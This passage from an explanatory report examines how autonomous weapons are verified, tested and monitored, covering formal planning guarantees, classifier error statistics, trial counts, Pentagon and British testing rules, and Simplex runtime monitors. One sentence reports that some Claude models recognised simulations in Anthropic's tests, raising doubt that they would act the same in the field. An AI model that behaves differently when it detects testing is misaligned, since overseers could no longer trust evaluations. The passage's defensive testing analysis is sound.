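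They then simulated a survey by a REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped submarine, with three areas to cover and 60,000 units of energy. Strong opposing currents occurred at random. During the first survey the submarine used 23,284 units instead of the expected 14,400. The software raised its estimate of energy use by 62 per cent and dropped one area from the plan. The submarine surveyed the more valuable of the two that remained and reached the pick-up point.

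Bride and colleagues conclude that the new plan, which no person had reviewed, was formally guaranteed to meet the mission requirements. The guarantee was only as reliable as the energy estimate, which had just proved badly wrong. The submarine returned because it had energy in reserve and measured its actual use, so the episode is better evidence for replanning than for the proof. An aircraft with OBJECTIVE could also correct a fuel estimate by measuring its fuel, but it has no instrument that measures whether a truck belongs to the enemy.

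The approach is also slow when the plan is detailed. Bride and colleagues timed it on the kind of chip a modified REMUS-100 carries.

| Areas to survey | Choosing the sequence of areas | Also choosing where to enter and leave each one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.2 s |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40 s |
| 5 | 0.16 s | 291 s |

A REMUS-100 cruises at 5.4 km/h and covers about 440 m in 291 seconds. In the same time, the aircraft in OBJECTIVE would fly 16 km at 200 km/h. For faster vehicles, Bride and colleagues suggest that a quick planner without guarantees could propose a plan and the verified model could then simulate it. Checking one sequence takes far less time than searching through all of them. Either way, other software has to turn the plan into movements of the rudder and propeller, and they left verifying that step to future work.

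### Mission guarantees for robots that search for weapons

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and Damian Lyons led a project for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency that included the environment in the model. Arkin, Lyons and colleagues, in *Getting it Right the First Time*, imagine that terrorists have hidden a biological weapon in a basement and that a robot has to find it. The robot may get only one attempt, so its operator wants to know beforehand how likely it is to succeed. They define the answer as

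mission effectiveness = P(finishing in time, if everything else works) × P(everything else works).

"Everything else" covers the hardware, the robot's basic software, the radio link and the people. If the two probabilities were 85 and 95 per cent, the mission would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Analysing the mission program gives only the first probability.

The designer picks models of the robot, its sensors and the building from a library, and a program called VIPARS works out how errors in movement and sensing accumulate. VIPARS keeps a probability distribution for quantities such as the robot's position and updates it at each step. This avoids much of the growth in the number of states that would come from listing them one by one.

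The group compared the predictions with a real four-wheeled robot's performance on two missions that resemble ROUTE and OBJECTIVE. On the first, the robot had to drive through a series of waypoints up a ramp, along a corridor and into a room. VIPARS predicted a 72 per cent chance of success, and the robot succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, or 70 per cent. On the second, the robot had to explore a room and find the weapon within 60 seconds. VIPARS predicted an 85 per cent chance of success, and the robot succeeded in 88 of 106 runs, or 83 per cent.

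These matches are impressive, although the results of 40 runs are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 55 and 82 per cent. The perception task was also easy. The "weapon" was a red bucket that the robot recognised by its colour, and the room was mostly empty, with no other red buckets added. The experiment therefore supports the calculation for movement errors and search time, but hardly tests it for false alarms.

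Lyons, Arkin and colleagues later added obstacles in uncertain positions and software that estimates the robot's location from a map. They ran each of two waypoint missions 50 times. Predictions were good when success was very likely or very unlikely, and poor in between. With a 415-second time limit on one mission, VIPARS predicted an 18 per cent chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 76 per cent of trials. Lyons and colleagues advise against missions whose limits fall in this uncertain range. In another calculation, a robot without the map-based software always hit something, but moving the last waypoints by 15 cm made the mission succeed. When results are this sensitive, a small error in the model of the building can reverse the prediction.

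### From classifier errors to a mission probability

VIPARS needs a model of the sensors. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to build one from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier assigns each label to each true type of object. Developers of classifiers already measure these frequencies.

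In one example, a car drives towards a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at that stretch if it holds a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop earlier in any case. At each step, a classifier labels what is on the pavement, and the car acts as if the label were correct.

| Label | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing |
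|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the truth, for example that there is a pedestrian, and use that column of the matrix.
2. For each position and speed of the car, work out what the car would do after each of the three labels.
3. Give each move the probability of the label that causes it, and add the probabilities if several labels cause the same move.
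4. Calculate the probability that the resulting sequence of moves satisfies the temporal-logic formula.

Steps 1 to 3 produce a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. Existing software can carry out step 4 even for chains with billions of states.

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts at its top speed of 10 units. It can lose only one unit of speed per step, so it has to brake at every step to stop in time. "Pedestrian" and "other object" both make it brake, and together they have a probability of 12/15. This has to happen nine times, and the tenth label has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is therefore

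(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 9 per cent,

although each single look is right two times out of three. A slower car has more chances to recover from a wrong label and does better. The same classifier can thus be adequate for one way of driving and useless for another, which the matrix alone would not show.

Badithela and colleagues also found that no setting of the classifier was best for every requirement. Making it report pedestrians more readily helps the car stop when it should, but also makes it stop unnecessarily. In a weapon, the corresponding choice is between missing fewer radars and attacking fewer other vehicles, and a commander can use the calculation to see how each setting would affect the whole mission.

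The method assumes that the object on the pavement never changes. It also assumes that an error at one step has no effect on the next, because it applies the same matrix to every look.

### Two looks at each vehicle

To apply the method to OBJECTIVE, take one of the 1,996 vehicles in the area that are not hostile radars. Suppose the aircraft attacks only if two looks both classify the vehicle as a hostile radar, and each look misclassifies a non-target 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of attacking this vehicle is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The probability that the aircraft attacks none of the 1,996 is

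(1 − 0.0001)¹⁹⁹⁶ ≈ 82 per cent.

This ignores the cap of two attacks. With the cap, the answer would also depend on the order in which the aircraft meets radars and other vehicles.

The looks may well not be independent, because the same camera is examining the same truck in the same light. Suppose that after a wrong first look, the second look repeats the error 30 per cent of the time. The probability of attacking the vehicle becomes 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000, and the chance of no wrong attack falls to

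(1 − 0.003)¹⁹⁹⁶ ≈ 0.25 per cent.

The expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.2 to about 6. Much lower repeat rates are enough to do serious damage.

| How often the second look repeats an error | Chance of attacking a given non-target | Chance of no wrong attack in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 5% | 5 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 10% | 10 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 30% | 30 in 10,000 | 0.25% |

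A confusion matrix for single looks is the same in all four rows, so an engineer who multiplied its entries correctly would get 82 per cent each time.

The Markov chain can represent repeated errors if the engineer adds a state for "misclassified once" with its own probabilities. Measuring those probabilities takes more data than measuring the matrix. A trial with 1,000 non-targets produces only about ten wrong first looks, and only those ten show how often a second look repeats the error. A different viewing angle or another kind of sensor may reduce the repeat rate, but the tester has to measure the reduction as well. An enemy can also raise the repeat rate on purpose with a decoy that looks and transmits like a radar.

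Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray extended the method in 2023 with matrices that vary with the distance to the object, since classifiers usually do worse on distant objects. They also replaced object types with the statements that the planning software uses. For OBJECTIVE, confusing a bus with a milk lorry would then count as harmless, because the aircraft should attack neither.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* addresses uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. It presents a way to estimate them from operational data, before and during a mission, using conservative statistics that allow for several different starting assumptions. This reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure does, but the result may be too imprecise to use. If an engineer knows only that the repeat rate is between 1 and 30 per cent, the chance of no wrong attack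 is between 82 and 0.25 per cent.

### Verifying the neural network itself

Measuring a classifier's errors would matter less if engineers could prove that it makes none. A neural network is a fixed calculation once training ends, so they can prove some of its properties. For example, a toy classifier might report a radar if 0.6*a* − 0.4*b* is above 0.2, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels. For an image with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the result is 0.28. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the result can fall by at most 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.4), to 0.23, so the classifier will still report a radar. Changes of 0.1 can lower the result to 0.18, so the proof fails for changes of that size.

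In a real network, many of the artificial neurons, its small units of calculation, switch between two formulas depending on their input. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of formulas, so verification programs have to rule out large groups at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Those networks had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state requirements in physical terms, such as what the system should advise when the other aircraft is far away.

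Verification programs have improved greatly since then. By 2025, the best entries in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, could prove properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters. As in the toy example, the property is usually that the classifier's answer for a particular image stays the same under small changes to its pixels, often too small for a person to notice.

Such a proof would rule out some ways of deceiving OBJECTIVE's classifier, such as slightly altering an image that it otherwise classifies correctly, but it wouldn't show that the original classification was correct. If the network mistakes a broadcast van for a radar, the proof can establish that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. Mud, camouflage nets and a new viewing angle also change an image far more than these proofs cover.

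Engineers would like to prove that the network reports a radar only when the image shows one, but they still have no formula for which images show a radar. Badithela and colleagues cite work arguing that specifying human-level perception in this way is not realistic, because an image has so many pixels. Faster verification programs will extend proofs to larger networks and larger changes, but they can't provide that formula.

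### What AI-written proofs can add

AI systems have recently become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check line by line, including proofs that solve problems mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The same skill is useful for proving that programs are correct, which used to take so much expert work that most developers never tried.

AI-written proofs could fill several of the gaps in the work on robots. Bride and colleagues have published a version of their task definitions in Isabelle/HOL, a language for computer-checked proofs. A team might use AI to do the laborious part of extending the guarantees from the plan down to the rudder commands. Lyons and colleagues warn that people who rewrite a robot's software by hand in a formal language may verify something different from what the robot runs. An AI system could instead write proofs about the actual program,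 and write new ones after every update. For OBJECTIVE, good candidates for such proofs are the attack counter, the boundary with its safety margin, and the rule that a recall stops an attack.

A proof still starts from premises. An AI system could prove that the chance of attacking none of 1,996 non-targets is at least 81 per cent if each look errs 1 per cent of the time, the second look repeats an error no more than 1 per cent of the time, and errors on different vehicles are independent. The theorem would be correct, and nobody would need to check it by hand. But even a better proof could not establish that the premises are true of trucks in a particular district, because that depends on the cameras, the vehicles and the enemy.

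Trying to prove WANTED would still be worthwhile, because a computer can check a proof only if every premise is written down. Those premises would include the assumption that connects CHECKED to WANTED, which a commander or reviewer could then question.

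## What testing can establish, and what governments require

The calculations for OBJECTIVE depend on premises such as a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which must be measured in trials. Trials can also reveal faults that nobody thought to model. How much trials establish depends on how many independent cases they include and how closely those cases resemble the mission.

### Running and scoring a trial

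To test OBJECTIVE, a force could fill 20 by 20 km of a test range with vehicles and send up the aircraft without live missiles. When the software would release a missile, it records the aim point, and a simulation calculates what the missile would have hit. Each vehicle carries a satellite tracker, so the testers know afterwards where it was. The trackers should store their data rather than transmit it, because the aircraft might pick up the signals.

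Someone also has to define the correct classification of each vehicle in a trial. An inspector can check whether a truck carries a radar, but not whether it is hostile, because every vehicle on the range belongs to the same side. The test director therefore assigns roles in a script: four radar trucks are hostile, an identical one belongs to an airport, and one crew will surrender at 10:40. The aircraft can identify these roles only from signs that the director provides, such as markings, radio signals or a database entry. The trial measures how well the aircraft reads those signs. Intelligence analysts must judge whether a real enemy or a real airport would display them.

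The testers should write the scoring rules before the flight, or they will be tempted to excuse awkward results. For OBJECTIVE, the rules might be:

| What the aircraft did | Score |
|---|---|
| Attacked a hostile radar within all the limits | Correct attack |
| Attacked anything else | Wrong attack |
| Attacked a hostile radar but would have caused more harm nearby than the order allows | Wrong attack |
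| Saw a hostile radar and classified it as something else | Missed target |
| Failed to search ground that the specification required it to cover | Search failure |
| Held fire because the evidence was inconclusive | Unresolved, with a separate limit |

The third row follows the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement. In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which FAS quotes, that definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" as well as attacks on the wrong object. The directive also lists decoys, jamming and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. A tester therefore has to count a wrong attack even if a decoy provoked it.

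### How many trials are enough

Suppose the aircraft completes *n* independent trials without a wrong attack. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, testers rule out every failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. For a rate of 1 per cent,

0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 5.004 per cent and 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95 per cent,

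so they need 299 trials. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate. If one failure occurs, the testers need more trials to support the same claim.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

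An aircraft that meets the requirement can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent allowed, it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

The amount of flying needed for a test depends heavily on what counts as one trial. If a trial is a whole mission, 299 trials take about 600 flying hours. If a trial is an encounter with one vehicle, a single mission provides almost 2,000, and 15 missions provide the 30,000 needed to show a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, a mission that passes 1,996 non-targets still has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false report. If every false report led to an attack, the rate would have to be about 1 in 200,000 to keep the chance of a wrong attack below 1 per cent per mission. Showing that rate takes nearly 600,000 encounters, or 299 full missions. Counting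 encounters instead of missions therefore saves no flying if the commander wants the same assurance about a whole mission.

The detection rate needs its own trial, with many more radars than the four in a realistic mission. If the classifier's true detection rate is 95 per cent and the requirement is 90 per cent, testers need nearly 200 encounters with radars to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating that the classifier meets the requirement.

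### Why a route test needs fewer flights

After 20 flights under ROUTE, an engineer has 20 measured distances as well as 20 pass-or-fail results. Suppose the aircraft's greatest distance from any of the six points averages 20 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m. The 50 m limit is then six standard deviations above the average. If the distances follow a bell curve, the 20 flights show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 flight in 1,000 would miss a point. If the engineer recorded only that all 20 flights passed, they would show, at the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below 14 per cent.

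The bell curve is an assumption that would not hold under jamming. But the engineer can check the measurements for signs of trouble, because a flight that passes 45 m from a point is a warning even though it succeeds. A classifier that correctly rejects a broadcast van gives no comparable warning. Its confidence score might, but scores are least reliable for unfamiliar vehicles, where a warning would be most useful.

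Recent drone trials show that flight is much easier to measure than judgement. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of small drone at Fort Carson in Colorado. All 11 types tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 km in the first competition earlier in the year. Anyone can check these distances on a map. Each type flew about 81 sorties on average, and even if all 81 succeeded, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the type's failure rate was below 3.6 per cent.

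### Independent and representative trials

The figure of 30,000 is valid only if each encounter is an independent test. A range might have 300 vehicles, and the aircraft might fly past each of them 100 times. If the classifier always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, the last 99 passes of each vehicle add no information, and the testers have only 300 independent trials.

Usually the truth lies in between. Statisticians who work with such groups use a correlation *r*, which is 0 if results for the same vehicle are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With *m* passes per vehicle, *n* encounters are worth roughly

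*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. For 30,000 encounters with 300 vehicles and no false alarms, this gives:

| Correlation *r* | Worth about this many independent encounters | False-alarm rate shown to be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.3 | 980 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If a test produces no false alarms, the testers can't measure how strongly false alarms cluster, so they have to assume a value for *r* or find more vehicles. Trials that share the same weather, light or direction of approach can also have correlated results.

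The test vehicles must also resemble those in the mission area. If 1 per cent of them are broadcast vans, 30,000 random encounters include only about 300 vans. No errors on those 300 would show only that the false-alarm rate for vans is below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the aircraft would have an 18 per cent chance of reporting at least one of 20 vans in the area as a radar. The overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would still be correct, but it would mostly reflect vehicles that are unlikely to be mistaken for radars.

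Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Ten kinds of vehicle, six of terrain, five of weather, four of light, four distances and three kinds of camouflage make 14,400 combinations, and testing each 299 times would take 4.3 million trials. Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it only requires every pair of conditions to occur together at least once. This example needs at least 60 tests, one for each pairing of vehicle and terrain. The method is good at finding a fault that appears whenever snow and camouflage netting coincide. It can't measure how often a rarer fault occurs, and it may miss one that needs three conditions at once.

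### Enemy adaptation and software updates

A trial measures performance against the enemy that the testers imagined on that date. Suppose it shows a failure rate of 1 per cent per mission, and each week there is a 2 per cent chance that the enemy finds a deception that raises the rate to 50 per cent. After ten weeks, the chance that the enemy has found it is 18 per cent, and the expected failure rate is

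0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1% ≈ 10 per cent,

although nobody has touched the aircraft. The figures are invented, but the effect is real, and more trials before the war would not have prevented it. A test report should therefore name the countermeasures that the testers tried and say when commanders should stop relying on it.

An update raises the same question, because the aircraft has changed even if the enemy has not. The 30,000 encounters are evidence about the old classifier. Testers can replay the recorded images through the new one overnight and examine each image on which the two disagree, a technique called differential testing. This is quick and worth doing after every update, but it will not reveal mistakes that both versions make. Replay also works poorly for testing decisions, because if the new software would have turned left where the old software turned right, there are no recordings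 of what its camera would have seen.

A test also provides weaker evidence when it is used repeatedly. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, to the same 299 trials. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of completing them with no failures. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes, although none is better than the others. A supplier can therefore pass without cheating, simply by keeping the version that did best.

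### Simulation and the search for failures

Testers cannot fly 600,000 varied encounters for each new version of the software, so much of the testing takes place in simulators. There, they can simulate surrenders, crashes and clinics beside radars without endangering anyone. They also know the truth about every object, including its status, because a programmer defined it.

Suppose 2 per cent of the vehicles in the mission area are of kinds missing from the simulator, and the classifier wrongly identifies 10 per cent of those as radars. The real false-alarm rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500, even if the aircraft makes no errors in a billion simulated encounters. Those encounters would measure its performance very precisely, but only in the simulator.

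Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a range. If the simulator predicts that the classifier will confuse a van with a radar beyond 3 km, they can park a van on the range and fly towards it. If the results agree, that is evidence that the simulator is accurate for vans in that light and terrain. The results can differ greatly even for simple tasks, as they did on one of the waypoint missions that Lyons, Arkin and colleagues ran. If software can recognise a simulation, as some Claude models did in Anthropic's tests, testers also can't assume that it would act the same way in the field. An ordinary image classifier can't recognise that it is being run in a simulation, though the artificial look of simulated images can affect its output.

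Testers who want to estimate a failure rate should draw scenarios in the proportions expected on the mission, while those looking for faults should choose scenarios where faults are likely. Suppose the classifier mistakes 0.2 per cent of broadcast vans for radars. A random trial of 6,000 encounters includes about 60 vans and has only an 11 per cent chance of revealing this error. If the testers make half of the encounters vans, they can expect to see it about six times.

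They then have to weight the results, because vans are only 1 per cent of the vehicles in the area. The van errors add 0.01 × 0.002, or 2 in 100,000, to the overall false-alarm rate. If the other 3,000 encounters produce no errors, they show only that the rate for everything else is below 1 in 1,000. A force needs both kinds of trial, because the targeted one has found a fault that the random one would probably miss, but it supports a weaker claim about the overall rate.

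The search for failures can be automated, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes automated outlier search, boundary testing and adversarial testing among its methods. In a boundary test, a program might move a simulated van closer to the aircraft, turn it and dim the light until the classifier changes its answer, then explore the conditions around that point. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because a different search might have found one. The guidebook also warns that when a component's inner workings are hidden, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

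### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) called full testing of autonomous systems "increasingly infeasible" because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. It also found that nobody was writing or analysing requirements for these systems to ensure that testers could verify them. It proposed gathering evidence from the first designs onwards and letting each stage of testing build on the last. The strategy quoted an earlier finding by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, that autonomous technology already in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the demands of recent wars. In 2023, a National Academies study of AI testing in the US Air Force recommended that the service appoint a senior leader to champion such testing.

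The main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires systems to function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and it aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The word "minimise" sets no numerical threshold, so one programme could stop at 299 clean trials and another at 30,000, and both could say that they had minimised failures as far as was practicable. The requirement to function against adaptive adversaries is more demanding. A tester could meet it by hiring a team to play the enemy, giving it time to study the aircraft, and letting it change its camouflage between flights, but the results would cover only the tricks that this team thought of.

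The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed instructions for operational testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, while developmental testing helps engineers improve the design. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. In mid-2026, it still appeared without changes in *DoW Issuances*, the department's official list under its newer name, the Department of War.

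The manual deals directly with the problem of repeated attempts. It separates the data for a classifier into four sets:

- Developers use a training set to teach the model.
- They use a validation set to adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
- Testers keep an independent test set to themselves. It has no example in common with the others and includes conditions the model has not met before.

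If testers follow this rule and replace the independent set before suppliers can learn from it, suppliers can't test all 20 versions from the earlier example on it in the hope that one passes by chance.

Testers must also measure how often a system performs tasks that nobody intended and how well users can predict its behaviour, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope. Their tests must include attempts to deceive the AI and data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data. After fielding, the programme needs criteria for when to run new tests and a way to detect when incoming data has drifted from the test data. Testers must also support ways to return a system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

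The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum false-alarm rate. Its example metrics are accuracy, precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the detection rate). Precision depends on how common targets are, so it is informative only if targets are as rare in the test data as on the mission. The manual does instruct testers to use representative data.

The larger gap is that the manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the department intends to add when testing procedures mature. The manual would therefore not cover a policy that learned in simulation where to search and when to attack, or a language model that turns a commander's words into tasks. These components would take over most of the decisions in an order like OBJECTIVE. The directive still applies to a weapon that contains them, but the weapon's testers have less detailed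 guidance.

Good scores for components may not be enough either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cautions that a module's technical metrics may not correlate directly with operational performance, and advises programme offices to revise their metrics with testers and operators from early on. For example, a new version of a classifier might halve its false-alarm rate by taking twice as long over each image. The aircraft would then search less ground, which would show up in a trial of the whole mission but not in a test of the classifier alone.

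### Britain's JSP 936

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It directs the ministry's own organisations on managing AI throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for compliance. Because it covers everything from office software to weapons, a single error rate would make no sense. A British team testing OBJECTIVE would therefore have to propose an error rate and persuade those officers that it was adequate.

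### The test office and the Senate bill

In the United States, much of the work of enforcing testing requirements falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the military services' operational tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, saying that many of its functions were redundant. Carroll Quade was temporarily performing the director's duties when DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two thirds.

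The same article reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defence policy. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would also require DOT&E to ensure that autonomous weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would make mistaken attacks much easier to investigate. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

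The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation has learned much from such reports. For a weapon, the difficulty is again finding out what actually happened. If an aircraft destroys a milk lorry behind enemy lines and reports hitting a radar, nobody may ever report the error. The repository would also need the number of missions flown, because ten wrong attacks in 100 missions call for a different response from ten in 10,000.

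None of this is law yet. The House and Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two versions still differ. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, a test and evaluation repository, regional test hubs, an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes, and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. None of its headings mentions autonomous weapons or an incident repository. The committee's rules may be in another title, or the House text may not include them.

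### Fielding early or testing first

Supporters of faster fielding point to the speed of the enemy. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who will not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The approved mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent quotes from the November memo, also emphasizes speed. The command is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned capabilities and adapt them, and the mission does not mention testing.

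There is a serious statistical argument for using new weapons early. If enemy adaptation makes test results worthless within months, a year-long trial measures performance against an enemy that has since changed. Early use provides evidence about real terrain, civilians and countermeasures, which no test range can fully imitate. Delay also harms people if the new weapon would have been more accurate than the one troops keep using. The Gauntlet competitions suggest that quick cycles of trial and redesign work, at least for flight range. GAO, Congress's auditing office, likewise wants weapons programmes to involve testers early and test iteratively, with digital twins (detailed computer models of particular systems). The Pentagon fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

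The case for testing weapons before fielding them rests on who would be harmed if they failed in use. In the letter of June 2026, Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidental attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in host countries. An ally might then restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded system. If Gallego is right, random trials understate the risk, because the enemy will look for situations where failure does the most political damage.

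Learning from armed use is also slow. Suppose 5 per cent of missions end in a wrong attack. A force that stops at the first wrong attack will fly 20 missions on average before it discovers the problem. If it notices only half of its wrong attacks, it will make two on average before it stops. Flying 20 missions on a test range would be inexpensive and would avoid the deaths that wrong attacks cause in battle.

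The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which is behind the revision of the directive, calls for both speed and testing. Gallego quotes its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification to give appropriate confidence in AI systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, which ended on 3 October, to develop standard methods for this. Standard methods could speed up fielding without weakening the testing, since programmes would not have to invent and defend their own. Shortening the deadline while keeping the old methods would mean fewer trials, which would support only a weaker claim about the system.

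A force can get much of the benefit of early use by fielding the aircraft only to search. The aircraft records which vehicles it would have attacked, and analysts check those choices against other sources. Fifteen such missions yield about 30,000 encounters under real conditions, though not all of them are independent, and analysts will be unable to determine the status of some vehicles. A wrong choice only takes up an analyst's time. The force could then permit the aircraft to attack in the kinds of area where its record is good, and withdraw that permission after an update or a new enemy deception until the record is good again. This works for hunting radars, because the hunt can usually wait for more evidence. It is harder to apply to defence against incoming missiles, because the force may have no other protection while it waits.

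## Limiting and monitoring the mission while it runs

A force can withdraw an aircraft's permission to attack when the enemy finds a new deception, but only if somebody notices the deception, and by then the aircraft may be in the air and out of contact. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, components that check a requirement during the mission and trigger a fallback when the system is about to violate it. A monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly because it only has to recognise one kind of violation in time to prevent it, not predict everything the main software might do.

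### The Simplex design

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex main controller that nobody can fully verify runs the vehicle until it nears a limit, when a simpler backup controller takes over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts besides the vehicle: the main controller, the backup controller, a monitor for the limit, and decision logic that selects which command reaches the vehicle. Engineers focus verification on the last three, and they can update the main controller without repeating that work. ASTM International, a standards organisation, based its F3269 standard for unmanned aircraft on this design. A second version of the standard also allows other ways of correcting unsafe commands.

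The design has already saved lives in F-16s. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was the pilot, which shows that the monitor works without information about how the main controller makes decisions.

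The system's designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. They had a practical reason for this. One pilot had told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A commander whose aircraft kept abandoning missions needlessly would likewise be tempted to loosen the limits.

### One cycle of the monitor

Take the boundary in OBJECTIVE. An aircraft can be inside the area and still be certain to leave it, just as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit the wall. The monitor therefore has to check whether the aircraft can still turn back. Suppose the backup manoeuvre is a level turn with the wings banked at 30 degrees. At 200 km/h, or 55.6 m/s, the radius of the turn is

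*v*² / (*g* × tan 30°) = 55.6² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 545 m.

Ten times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading.
2. The main controller proposes a command, such as flying straight on towards a truck near the boundary.
3. The monitor calculates where that command would put the aircraft a tenth of a second later, about 6 m further on.
4. From that predicted position, it simulates the backup turn.
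5. If the simulated turn stays inside the area with 100 m to spare for position error, the decision logic passes the command on unchanged.
6. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the aircraft begins the backup turn.
7. Once the aircraft is heading back into the area, the main controller regains control.

An aircraft flying straight at the boundary would begin to turn about 645 m before reaching it. It can always make this turn, because the decision logic accepts a command only after the monitor has confirmed that the aircraft could still turn back afterwards. This holds for the whole flight, whatever commands the main controller sends, as long as the aircraft starts in a safe position.

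Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the backup controller need not be verifiable in advance, because runtime checks on its plans are enough. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s.

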